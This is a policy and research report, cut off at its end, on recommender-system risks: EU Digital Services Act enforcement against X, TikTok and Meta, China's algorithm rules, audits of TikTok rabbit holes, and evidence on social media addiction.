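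The report mentions filter bubbles only in scattered places. Under freedom of information, it raises the risk that people lack access to a plurality of opinions, but it attributes this to moderators who remove too much and to abuse that silences people, not to personalisation. Under public security, it says that personalised or engagement-driven recommenders may "reduce exposure to pluralistic sources". Under civic discourse, the main complaint about recommenders is that platforms show people too little political content. There is little evidence that filter bubbles make people more partisan, so leaving filter bubbles out of the Act's list probably does little harm.

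The second report goes further than recital 83 on addiction. It says that engagement-based recommenders may lead to addiction-like behaviour even if none of the content is harmful. A feed of only cooking videos could therefore pose a systemic risk if enough people could not stop watching.

Some companies accept part of this. TikTok's 2025 assessment, as quoted by the Board, lists "extended use of the Platform" among the factors that could affect young users' well-being, but adds that this could depend on the individual's circumstances and choices. The clothing retailer Zalando writes that people could perceive parts of its design as addictive or manipulative. In 2026 the Commission accused both TikTok and Meta of addictive design, and in November it preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to deal with the rabbit holes in its feed (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for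 Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026; MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### How platforms assess themselves

The companies make the first assessment themselves. They usually estimate how severe and how probable each risk would be without safeguards, then how much risk remains with safeguards in place. Watolla (2026) reviewed these assessments in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* and found them hard to compare. Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google uses no scale. Facebook put hate speech at tier 4 before safeguards and tier 2 after them. Those tiers don't measure how many people saw hate speech or how much the ranking contributed.

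Companies can also choose what to blame for the risks they report. In its 2024 report, which Watolla quotes, X wrote that "bad actors can misuse the service" and described many of its risks as extensions of problems offline. That is partly true, but an assessment limited to misuse will miss harm that the ranking causes when everyone uses the site as intended. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, used this distinction between misuse and structural risk as one of four tests when they reviewed the companies' second round of reports.

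Another weakness is that a company may leave part of its service out of its risk assessment. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three annual reports assessed the risks of Grok, the chatbot built into the site. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real people, and at least 23,000 sexualised images of children spread on X. A company could leave a new recommender out of its assessment in the same way, though ranking was not the main problem in this case.

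The Act does provide outside checks. The companies must pay for an independent audit every year, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, found "clear areas for immediate improvement" in the first audits of recommenders. The Commission can also reject a company's assessment. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly analysed the risk of scam advertisements. It said that Meta had identified this risk, but that the risk had remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. Meta can still contest the finding.

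The Act requires the Board to identify "best practices" for reducing risks, which would give companies something to compare themselves with. It has not yet done so. Watolla criticised the first report for listing measures without judging whether they worked, and for seldom making clear which source supported which claim. (Another of Watolla's criticisms, that the report covers only harms that have already happened, rests on a misreading. The sentence Watolla quotes says that the report does *not* give an overview of such harms.)

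The official announcement of the first report, reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, promised more on best practices in later editions as evidence accumulated. The second report sorts measures by type of service but does not call any of them best practices, or even good ones. Its list includes ranking for goals other than engagement, letting users reset their recommendations, and turning off autoplay for minors by default. The report warns that a measure may be common because it is cheap, and gives screen-time tools as an example of a measure that companies report using but that may not work.

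This caution is understandable, because a change that reduces one risk can increase another. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook, for instance, the chronological feed contained less uncivil content than the ranked one but more content from untrustworthy sources. Some civil society groups want companies to publish the results of their tests of recommenders and other risky features. These results would help regulators more than another list of measures, since only the companies can test a change on millions of users.

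### The case against X's recommender

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025 it ordered the company to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of that year. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, but for other breaches, which SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* lists as deceptive design, a lack of transparency about advertising and insufficient access to data for researchers. The law journal eucrim specifies that the last breached the part of Article 40 on public data. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposals to remedy the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

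On 26 January 2026, six days after X published the code of its new ranking system, the European Commission widened the recommender part of its existing investigation into X and opened a separate investigation into Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In the extended investigation, the Commission is examining whether X has properly assessed and reduced all the systemic risks of its recommenders, including the effect of switching to one based on Grok.

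The Commission appears to have announced no finding on the recommender by early December 2026, almost three years after it opened the original case. The Grok investigation was also undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the Act against child abuse images, which are clearly illegal, it will struggle with contested risks such as disinformation and addictive design. The United States government has also pressed the EU to enforce the Act less strictly.

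X could breach Article 34 by failing to assess its new recommender properly, even if the recommender turned out to be harmless, so a decision against X would not necessarily mean that its ranking amplifies hatred or extremism. A thorough assessment with reasonable safeguards could satisfy the law even if some harm remained. The investigation may be most useful for the evidence it uncovers, because the Commission can demand internal documents and data about the current model, while the published comparisons of X's feeds all tested older models.

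### China's rules on addiction and "information cocoons"

China's *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation* took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. They apply to recommenders of any size and share some requirements with the EU's Act. Companies must tell users about the recommender and explain roughly how it works. Under Article 17, they must also let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the software has attached to them.

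The Chinese rules on addiction are much more direct than the EU's. Article 8 forbids companies to set up algorithms that lead users to addiction or excessive spending, and Article 18 forbids them to use recommendations to get minors addicted to the internet. These bans apply whether or not a company has identified addiction as a risk of its service. But the rules do not define addiction, so the regulator decides when a popular feed becomes illegal.

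Article 12 of China's 2022 rules encourages companies, but does not require them, to limit narrowing by removing duplicate content and spacing similar items apart in the feed. The regulator took a harder line in November 2024, when it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of algorithms. The campaign's first task was to tackle "information cocoons" and addiction. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "information cocoon" in his book *Infotopia* (2006), and in China it now means much the same as "filter bubble". The regulator told platforms to build safeguards against cocoons, offer more varied content and stop pushing very similar items in ways that get users hooked.

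Narrowing and addiction can be separate problems, though the regulator treated them as one. Someone may get bored with a feed that shows only football and put the phone down, but find it harder to stop if the platform makes the feed more varied.

Little independent evidence shows whether the rules have made feeds more varied or less compulsive. Platforms have made visible changes; in 2025, for example, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, opened a website explaining its recommender. But to measure the effect on feeds, outsiders would need comparable records of what people saw before and after the campaign. The effect on children is also hard to separate from that of other restrictions. Douyin had already limited known users under 14 to 40 minutes a day in September 2021, before the rules existed.

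The Chinese rules cap fines at 100,000 yuan (roughly €12,000), which is tiny by EU standards, but the authorities have stronger ways to make companies obey. In 2018 they permanently closed Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke app owned by ByteDance, the company behind Douyin, over content they considered vulgar. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly for failing to respect "socialist core values" and promised to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

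The state also uses the 2022 rules to control what people see. Article 6 requires companies to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", official terms for content that the Communist Party approves of. Article 11 requires them to show such content in prominent places, including the first screen of the home page, lists of trending searches and pop-up windows. Article 13 bars them from distributing news from organisations the state does not permit. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the regulator, which publishes only part of what they file.

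A Chinese platform can therefore avoid being accused of creating an information cocoon by mixing football, cooking and official news, even if its users never see an argument against the government. Pariser worried most about people no longer seeing opposing political views, and the Chinese rules do nothing to prevent that. The state's definition of extremism raises a similar problem. Xinjiang's 2017 regulations treat face veils and "abnormal" beards as signs of extremism, so a recommender that followed them would suppress posts showing ordinary Muslim religious life along with calls to violence.

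## TikTok and repeated exposure to harmful videos

Filter bubbles and harmful content are usually separate complaints, because a narrow feed can consist entirely of harmless videos. On TikTok, the two coincide when a feed narrows to a theme such as self-harm or extreme dieting. Audits show that lingering on such videos can narrow an account's feed in this way within hours, but they don't show how many real users this happens to. In November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not dealt with the problem properly.

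### How a feed learns from watching

A new TikTok user gets a full feed at once, and the software starts learning from how long the person watches each video, whereas Facebook has little data for ranking posts until a new user adds friends or pages. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes documentation in which TikTok advises people who want to adjust their feed to "simply use and enjoy the app".

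*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which follows changed the feed more than likes or watch time did. But people follow accounts only occasionally, whereas they watch or skip every video they see. Narayanan's estimate of half a million records in four years, at an hour a day, equals about 340 records an hour.

A small calculation shows how quickly such records add up. Suppose that 5% of new users will keep watching sad videos if they get them. These people linger on 60% of the sad videos they see, and everyone else lingers on 20%. A new user sees five sad videos, lingers on four and skips one. Each time the user lingers, the odds that they belong to the 5% triple (0.6 / 0.2), and the skip halves them (0.4 / 0.8). The odds started at 1 to 19, so they are now

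(1/19) × 3⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 2.1 to 1

or a chance of about 68%. Five short videos can take less than two minutes. The numbers are invented and TikTok's model is far more complicated, but it can learn in the same way from very little evidence. It doesn't need any concept of depression, only a prediction that this person will watch.

Even a correct prediction of what will engage a user can serve that user badly. People may keep watching a video because it worries them. The German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that some people like or share a video because they want others to see it, rather than because they want more like it.

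### Videos about depression and suicide

The best-known test is Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023). The organisation and two technical partners set up 40 automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in the United States and Kenya, and analysed 31 of them. Each ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. To simulate different levels of interest in mental health, the accounts rewatched videos with certain words or hashtags and skipped the rest.

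After five or six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts interested in mental health were on that topic and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as accounts without that interest received. The researchers also checked 540 videos by hand and found that the potentially harmful share rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth.

Feeds changed faster when researchers scrolled manually than when they used automated accounts. An American account reached its twentieth video in less than three minutes, and 57% of the videos from then on concerned mental health problems. On a Kenyan account the change took 20 minutes, but 72% of the videos over the next 40 minutes concerned such problems. People can recognise a sad video without a relevant hashtag, so the automated accounts may understate how fast a feed can change. But a researcher looking for sad videos probably picks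 them out more consistently than most teenagers would.

The broad label "potentially harmful" covers videos that might hurt a young person who already has problems, from a caption about never coming first in anyone's life to posts that encourage suicide. In one hour, the American account received at least nine posts that romanticised, normalised or encouraged suicide. This is more alarming than the percentages, although it comes from a single account.

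Two years later, Amnesty International repeated the exercise in France for *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). Researchers manually ran three accounts, again posing as 13-year-olds, and watched every post about sadness or mental health twice. Depressive videos became common in their feeds within an hour. Within three to four hours, the accounts were shown videos that romanticised suicide or showed young people saying they intended to end their lives.

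The French study also used an automated test that measured a feed without changing it. Normally, measuring a feed changes it because TikTok's software uses each watched or skipped video to choose later ones. The test replayed up to 387 videos from one hand-run account's history on new accounts, waited half an hour, and then collected at least 201 recommendations from each without sending TikTok any data about watching or skipping them.

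Yan and Wu describe a 2025 audit with a different result. Gong and colleagues found that TikTok recommended more and more similar videos on broad subjects such as food and beauty, but they found no rabbit holes leading to extreme content on narrower subjects, including mental health. This may be compatible with Amnesty International's findings, since a feed can fill up with sad videos without the videos becoming more extreme. Amnesty International's main percentages measure how many such videos there were, not how extreme each one was.

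### Misogyny and politics

The closest test of hateful content is a British study, *Safer Scrolling* (2024). Kaitlyn Regehr and colleagues interviewed young people and used their answers to design TikTok accounts for several types of teenage boy, with interests such as loneliness or self-improvement. Over five days, the share of recommended videos with misogynistic content rose from 13% to 56%. The researchers counted objectifying and discrediting women as misogyny, so much of this content would be legal. The study used only a few accounts, but it suggests that a boy could come across hostility to women without looking for it.

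Audits of political content have given less consistent results. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues ran 323 experiments with automated accounts in three American states during the 2024 presidential campaign. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 12% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did, and the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Videos attacking the other party accounted for most of the imbalance.

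*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) compared politics with other divisive subjects. In the main test, eight accounts per topic each searched for 25 videos on one side of the topic and watched, liked and bookmarked them. The accounts then used the For You feed for about an hour a day for 15 days in September 2025. A language model picked out the videos that matched each account's views. The account watched, liked and bookmarked those and any cooking videos, and skipped the rest.

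| Topic | Videos on the topic shown to all eight accounts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccines | 126 | A few early on, then cooking took over |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 | Increased at first, but cooking overtook it after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Stayed ahead of cooking throughout |

Accounts that had searched for anti-vaccine videos received an average of only two videos on the subject in 15 days, the reverse of a rabbit hole. Popularity alone can't explain the difference from politics, because the leading hashtags for the two topics had been used a similar number of times. TikTok may therefore be able to keep a theme out of a feed even when the user has shown a clear interest in it, though the researchers could not tell whether the company was doing so deliberately.

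Accounts interested in one side of American politics mostly got videos from that side, but their feeds did not become more one-sided over time. In January 2026 the researchers added four accounts that watched videos from both sides equally. These accounts received far more videos opposing the American right than supporting it, and the share of political videos opposing it rose slightly, from about 85% to about 90%.

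That is the opposite of the slant Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2024. One possible explanation is that videos attacking whoever is in power attract the most attention. The same ranking would then have leaned right under a Democratic president and left under a Republican one. Neither study tested this, but Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may have influenced their result.

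### Whether "Not interested" works

TikTok says that users can correct their feeds, for instance by marking a video "Not interested". The option is easy to miss because it appears only in the "Share" menu or after a long press on the video. Kaplan and colleagues tested it on videos about cooking, fitness and sports betting. The last two topics can be harmful to some people.

Test accounts searched for and watched 25 videos on a topic, then went through 200 videos on the For You feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the others. Betting videos made up 44.5% of that feed, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything. Fitness videos rose from 1.5% to 38%, and cooking videos from 8.5% to 44.5%.

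The researchers then copied the viewing history of a cooking account to new accounts and used them in different ways. Because the new accounts started with identical histories, later differences between them came from how they were used or from chance.

| What the accounts did with further cooking videos | Cooking's share of the next 200 videos |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
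| Watched them, then marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

At least for a while, the button reduced cooking videos to about the level shown to an account with no history, even though the accounts using it had watched each video before rejecting it. In 15 longer runs across the three topics, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

The effect did not always last. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and started watching it again. If they had only skipped videos before, the topic came back in 11 of 15 runs, meaning they got significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. If they had used the button, it came back in 5 of 15. To some extent the feed was responding to renewed interest, which most users would want. This could be a serious problem for someone trying to give up betting, though these accounts watched every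 betting video they got, which is more than a brief lapse.

Real users report less success. In a poll of 1,000 French people aged 13 to 25 for Amnesty International, 69% had tried to avoid toxic content on social media, but only one in five said they had succeeded. The poll wasn't limited to TikTok, and its respondents may not have known about the button. Few people would press it on every unwanted video for hours, as the automated accounts did.

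### How far to trust the audits

TikTok audits are hard to repeat. When Matej Mosnar and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier ones in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), they had to alter the methods because the site and its content had changed and the original papers left out details. They found that results often held only for a short time, so a finding from 2023 is weak evidence about the feed in 2026. Amnesty International did get similar results two years apart in different countries, which is reassuring, but it chose the method and judged the videos itself both times.

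The larger problem is that automated accounts don't watch videos the way people do. Amnesty International's accounts consistently focused on one topic. Those in the drift audit also watched cooking videos, and cooking displaced most of the other topics. A sad teenager who also likes football may therefore have some protection that an account focused only on sad videos lacks. The extent of that protection is unclear because the drift audit did not include mental health.

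Small choices in the script also affect the results. In a pilot, Yan and Wu's accounts watched many partisan election videos without searching for anything, and TikTok did not give them a noticeably partisan feed. After the accounts searched for well-known partisan channels and watched 50 of those channels' videos a day for three days, 17 of 20 got feeds that matched their supposed politics. Researchers who had tried only the first method might have concluded that TikTok hardly personalises political content.

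*8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad'* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) combined 151 audits from 33 studies of YouTube, TikTok, Google Search, Amazon and other services, which reduces the influence of any one audit's script. On average, 8–10% of recommendations were "bad", meaning potentially harmful, and the figure varied little by platform or type of risk. In the audits that also counted good recommendations, about a quarter of recommendations steered users away from harm.

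This figure averages over audits, and researchers often audit accounts that they have trained to like harmful material, so it doesn't measure the share of harmful videos in an ordinary person's feed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary accounts get 1% harmful videos and trained accounts get 17%. If each kind makes up half of the audits, the average across audits is 9%. If only 2% of real users behave like the trained accounts, the average across users is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 17%, or about 1.3%.

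An average also doesn't show whether a few users see most of the harmful videos, and such repeated exposure is the main worry on TikTok. Hilbert and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is rough and chose the words "good" and "bad" to avoid suggesting precision. They did not try to measure whether the recommendations hurt anyone.

TikTok has far better evidence than any outside audit can provide. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained an internal review showing that the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case alone can't show what the videos contributed to his death. But comparing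 the control group with everyone else could show how much the changes reduced repetition among real users, and perhaps whether they improved people's well-being.

### The Commission's finding of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to adequately assess and reduce the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender. The same proceedings had already led to a preliminary finding on addictive design in February. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission is particularly concerned about minors and vulnerable adults.

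Martin reports that officials told journalists they had analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including some from the "what I eat in a day" trend. One such video is harmless to most people, but watching hundreds in a row may be harmful. Moderators can't solve this by deleting posts, because the risk comes from seeing so many of them.

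According to Isola, TikTok acknowledged much of this in its risk assessment for 2025, under the name "Concentrated Content". But it rated a whole group of risks together, from overuse to dangerous challenges, as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. To justify the lower rating, the company cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals don't indicate how often it shows people long runs of permitted videos.

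The Commission also judged TikTok's safeguards ineffective. The company uses what it calls dispersion models to break up runs of similar videos, but the Commission says they don't reduce repetition enough. It found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "Not interested" stops working after a while. According to the press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

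On this point the published evidence is more favourable to TikTok. In Kaplan and colleagues' test, the accounts watched each video before rejecting it, and the button still outweighed viewing time. But each phase of the test lasted only 200 videos, and the Commission's complaint is about what happens later. Outsiders cannot check the Commission's result, because officials are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. This secrecy is sensible for enforcement, but it adds to the problem of audits that nobody can repeat.

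The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be a drastic change, because the feed is based mostly on what users watch. It would protect people who linger on videos they would rather not see, but it would do less for a depressed teenager who feels understood by sad videos and asks for more of them.

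TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). The company can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms its view, it can impose a fine that Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie estimates could reach about €10 billion. The group complains that the proceedings have run since February 2024, and notes that the Commission could order interim measures if users risk serious harm.

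Lisa Dittmer, who works on the issue for Amnesty International, blames the delay partly on the Act, because regulators have to prove a breach without first setting clear standards. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) argues for binding design rules that companies would have to show they meet. In September 2026, the Commission proposed one such rule in its KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

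### What the finding means for politics and hate

The Commission's case is about mental health and body image. The Commission does not accuse TikTok of hiding opposing political views, recruiting extremists or spreading hatred, so the case is not evidence for those older charges. It does support part of Pariser's argument, that a feed can narrow without the user choosing this. But the Commission objects to repeated exposure to the same kind of content, whereas Pariser worried about the content people stop seeing.

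The same reasoning could fairly easily extend to misogyny. The videos in the British study were often lawful and became a problem through repetition, and the Act already lists gender-based violence as a risk. The Commission would still need evidence that such a feed harms women or changes how boys treat them, but the study measured only what the accounts received.

Political videos would be a harder case, because a feed full of one party's videos may be just what a committed supporter wants, and the national regulators have warned against treating unpleasant debate as a systemic risk. Even so, the remedy could also affect political videos, because TikTok would presumably have to stop using viewing time for every subject. People who watch political insults but never ask for them might then see fewer, though partisans who enjoy insults to the other side could still ask for more. In Milli and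 colleagues' simulation on Twitter, ranking by stated preferences made feeds less hostile overall, but mostly by removing attacks on the reader's own side.

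## Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

The European Commission's November 2026 finding against TikTok concerns feeds that keep showing the same kind of video. Earlier that year, the Commission had more broadly accused both TikTok and Meta of designing their apps in ways that lead people to use them compulsively, whatever the videos are about. There is good evidence that many people use social media more than they want to. Far fewer appear to have anything like a clinical addiction, and researchers have barely measured how much the recommender contributes to either problem.

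### What would count as an addiction

Many psychologists judge behavioural addictions by six criteria that Mark Griffiths set out in 2005. Applied to social media, they are:

- salience: the app dominates the person's thoughts and time
- mood modification: the person uses it to escape bad feelings
- tolerance: the person needs more of it to get the same effect
- withdrawal: the person becomes restless or upset without it
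- conflict: using it damages relationships, school or work
- relapse: attempts to cut down fail

The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, a widely used questionnaire, has one question for each of six addiction criteria, which people answer from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). Researchers disagree about which scores indicate addiction. Some count a person as addicted if at least four answers are 3 or higher, while others require a total of at least 24 out of 30. Someone who answers four questions with 3 and two with 1 is addicted under the first rule, but their total of 14 is 10 points below the threshold of the second.

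Conflict and relapse are better signs of addiction than salience and tolerance. A keen marathon runner may think about running all day and need longer and longer runs to feel satisfied, but she would need treatment only if running also damaged her life and she couldn't stop. The evidence for withdrawal from social media is weak. When Michael Wadsley and Niklas Ihssen (2023) asked about fifty people to give up social media for a week, they reported fewer positive emotions but also fewer negative ones, and no clear rise in craving.

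The World Health Organization's manual of diseases, ICD-11, recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder but has no entry for social media. A diagnosis of gaming disorder requires that a person loses control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite harm. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally last at least a year. The American Psychiatric Association's manual recognises only gambling as a behavioural addiction and lists gaming as a condition that needs more research.

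Industry-friendly critics rely heavily on this gap. In a statement on the EU's plans, ITIF (2026), an American think tank on technology policy, said that social media addiction "is not a recognized disorder" and cannot be diagnosed. It is right that the disorder is not recognized, but saying it cannot be diagnosed goes slightly too far. ICD-11 has a residual category for other addictive behaviours, and some researchers think severe cases of social media use belong there. A missing entry also doesn't prove that a condition doesn't exist, since gaming disorder had no entry in the ICD until ICD-11.

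### Addiction, problematic use and habit

Many researchers prefer the term "problematic use", which describes use that harms someone's life without implying that it works like a drug. The term avoids a dispute about causes, but it is vague, and studies of problematic use often rely on the same questionnaires as studies of addiction.

In a 2021 study, Liam Satchell and colleagues rewrote a social media addiction questionnaire to ask about spending time with friends in person, and 69% of the 807 people who took it qualified as addicted to their friends. Such questionnaires can easily mislead, because a high score can reflect strong attachment to something people value. Some people may still have a problem with social media.

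Habit is another possible explanation. A habit is a behaviour that a familiar situation triggers with little thought, such as opening Instagram in a lift. It may be harmless or even useful. People who want to break a habit often do better by changing the trigger than by relying on willpower. They might move the app off the home screen, for instance, although an addicted person would probably still look for it.

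People may also keep using an app they would rather be without because everyone else is on it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if other students stayed on the app. But the participants would on average have paid $28 to have most students at their university, including themselves, deactivate it. Such students might tell a survey that they wish they could quit, but turning off autoplay would not help them, because their difficulty is being the only one to leave.

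### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song avoided the clinical dispute in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They asked whether social media is habit-forming, meaning that using it today makes people want it more later, and whether people have a self-control problem, meaning that they use it more than they would have chosen in advance. Either can occur without the other. For example, people may form a habit of daily piano practice that they don't regret, or eat more cake at a wedding than they had planned without forming a habit.

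In spring 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their Android phone use. The experiment targeted Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, where the average participant spent a total of about two and a half hours a day.

To test for habit, the researchers offered a random group of participants $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. These participants used the targeted apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped (34% of the original effect) and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that (21%). Their use should have returned to normal at once if the payments had been the only reason for the reduction.

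To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day. When participants reached a limit, some could extend it immediately, while others had to wait up to 20 minutes or could not extend it at all. More than three-quarters of the group set limits tight enough to matter, although nobody paid them to use the tool. They would have had no reason to do so if they already used each app exactly as much as they wanted. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and stayed lower over the 12 weeks of the experiment.

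The participants didn't seem to take habits into account. They heard about the bonus three weeks before it started, so they could have made the paid weeks easier by cutting down early, but they hardly did so.

Allcott and colleagues then used a mathematical model to estimate how much people would use these apps if they had no self-control problems. Use would be 31% lower, or about 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits achieved, partly because habit magnifies any lasting change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better self-control directly cuts use by 10 minutes a day, and that each minute less in one period cuts use in the next by 0.3 minutes. In the long run, the total reduction is

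10 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14 minutes a day

The 31% is the model's estimate for minutes of use, not the share of people who are addicted, and different assumptions about habit and temptation would change it. The experiment also took place in the first months of the pandemic, did not target TikTok and included browsers, which people use for much besides social media. The finding that most people will accept limits on their own future use depends much less on the model and is the strongest evidence that overuse is common.

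### How many people have a problem

In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed about 380 American adults who used Instagram. Eighteen percent agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood blame the overestimates on news coverage, which mentions social media addiction far more often than social media habits.

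They also found that getting people to think of their own use as an addiction made them feel less in control and blame themselves more for overusing Instagram. A warning that an app is addictive could therefore make it slightly harder for people to cut down. But the finding is about how people felt during a study, and does not show that they later used Instagram more.

The 2% and 31% figures are compatible, because if nearly everyone scrolls for longer than they meant to, a large share of total use is unwanted even though very few people are ill. Most of the EU's proposed remedies would address unwanted use, whereas insurance and medical care are designed for people who are ill.

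Estimates for teenagers are higher. In 2022, 11% of adolescents in a World Health Organization survey of 44 countries and regions, mostly in Europe, showed signs of problematic social media use, up from 7% in 2018. The survey classed young people as problematic users if they answered yes to at least six of nine questions about symptoms such as neglecting other activities or lying about how much time they spent online. The figure is based on symptoms reported in a school questionnaire rather than on diagnoses, and it can't be compared directly with Anderson and Wood's.

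Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed about 4,300 American children for four years, starting at around age 10. Nearly a third reported increasingly compulsive use of social media, for example saying they had tried to use it less but couldn't. By the end of the study, these children were 2.14 times as likely to have shown suicidal behaviour as children whose compulsive use had stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behaviour.

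That last result matters for regulation because platforms can easily count minutes but know much less about whether someone wants to stop. However, the study doesn't establish that compulsive use caused the harm. Unhappy children may turn to their phones for relief, and family conflict or bullying could lead to both compulsive use and suicidal behaviour. The researchers adjusted for many such differences but could not randomly assign children to compulsive use.

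### What the recommender adds

Complaints about addictive design usually list four features together, though each works differently. The recommender makes the next post more appealing. Infinite scroll removes the end of the page, autoplay starts the next video without the user choosing to play it, and notifications bring people back after they leave.

The best evidence on the effect of ranking alone comes from the 2020 experiment on Facebook, in which a chronological feed reduced time on the site by about a fifth. Infinite scroll does not explain the difference, because both groups had it. But the experiment did not measure loss of control, and people may spend longer on a ranked feed because it shows them better posts. To show that ranking makes use more compulsive, researchers would need to compare how long people meant to stay with how long they actually stayed, under each ranking.

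In a brain-scan study, Conghui Su and colleagues (2021) showed users of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese version, videos the app had chosen for them and videos it recommended to new users. The personalised videos produced more activity in several parts of the brain, including one involved in reward. We would expect that whenever people see something they like, so the result does not show that users found it hard to stop watching.

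Some direct evidence that autoplay increases viewing comes from Netflix. In an experiment with 76 Netflix users, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that turning off autoplay reduced daily viewing time and session length. Autoplay skips past the natural stopping point at the end of an episode. The effect could be smaller on TikTok, where videos are so short that swiping to the next one takes hardly any effort.

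Facebook found that sending more notifications eventually lowered engagement. In a two-week experiment with 237 people in India, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) found that delivering notifications in three batches a day improved people's mood and sense of control over their phones. Switching notifications off altogether made people more anxious about what they were missing. There is less evidence on infinite scroll alone, partly because removing it means replacing it with something else, such as numbered pages or a "load more" button.

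Even good experiments on each feature could not assign each one a separate share of the blame, because the features affect one another. Suppose, for example, that a user has a 5% chance of closing the app after every post, and that better ranking reduces this to 4%. One version of the app has an endless feed, while the other pauses after every ten posts, and half the users who reach a pause leave there.

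| | Average posts seen, ordinary ranking | Average posts seen, better ranking | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless feed | 20 | 25 | 25% |
| Pause after every ten posts | 11.5 | 12.6 | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The same improvement in ranking adds five posts to a session in the endless feed and only about one in the feed with pauses. A regulator could therefore reduce the recommender's effect by requiring pauses, without changing the recommender itself. Infinite scroll would also have much less effect if the recommended posts were dull.

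Some assessments of addictive design count features instead of measuring their effects. AK Europa, which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes a study that used 55 questions and a traffic-light system to rate platforms' addictive potential. Infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications count against a platform. This method is useful for comparing apps, but it assumes the features are addictive and cannot test whether they are.

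### The findings against TikTok and Meta

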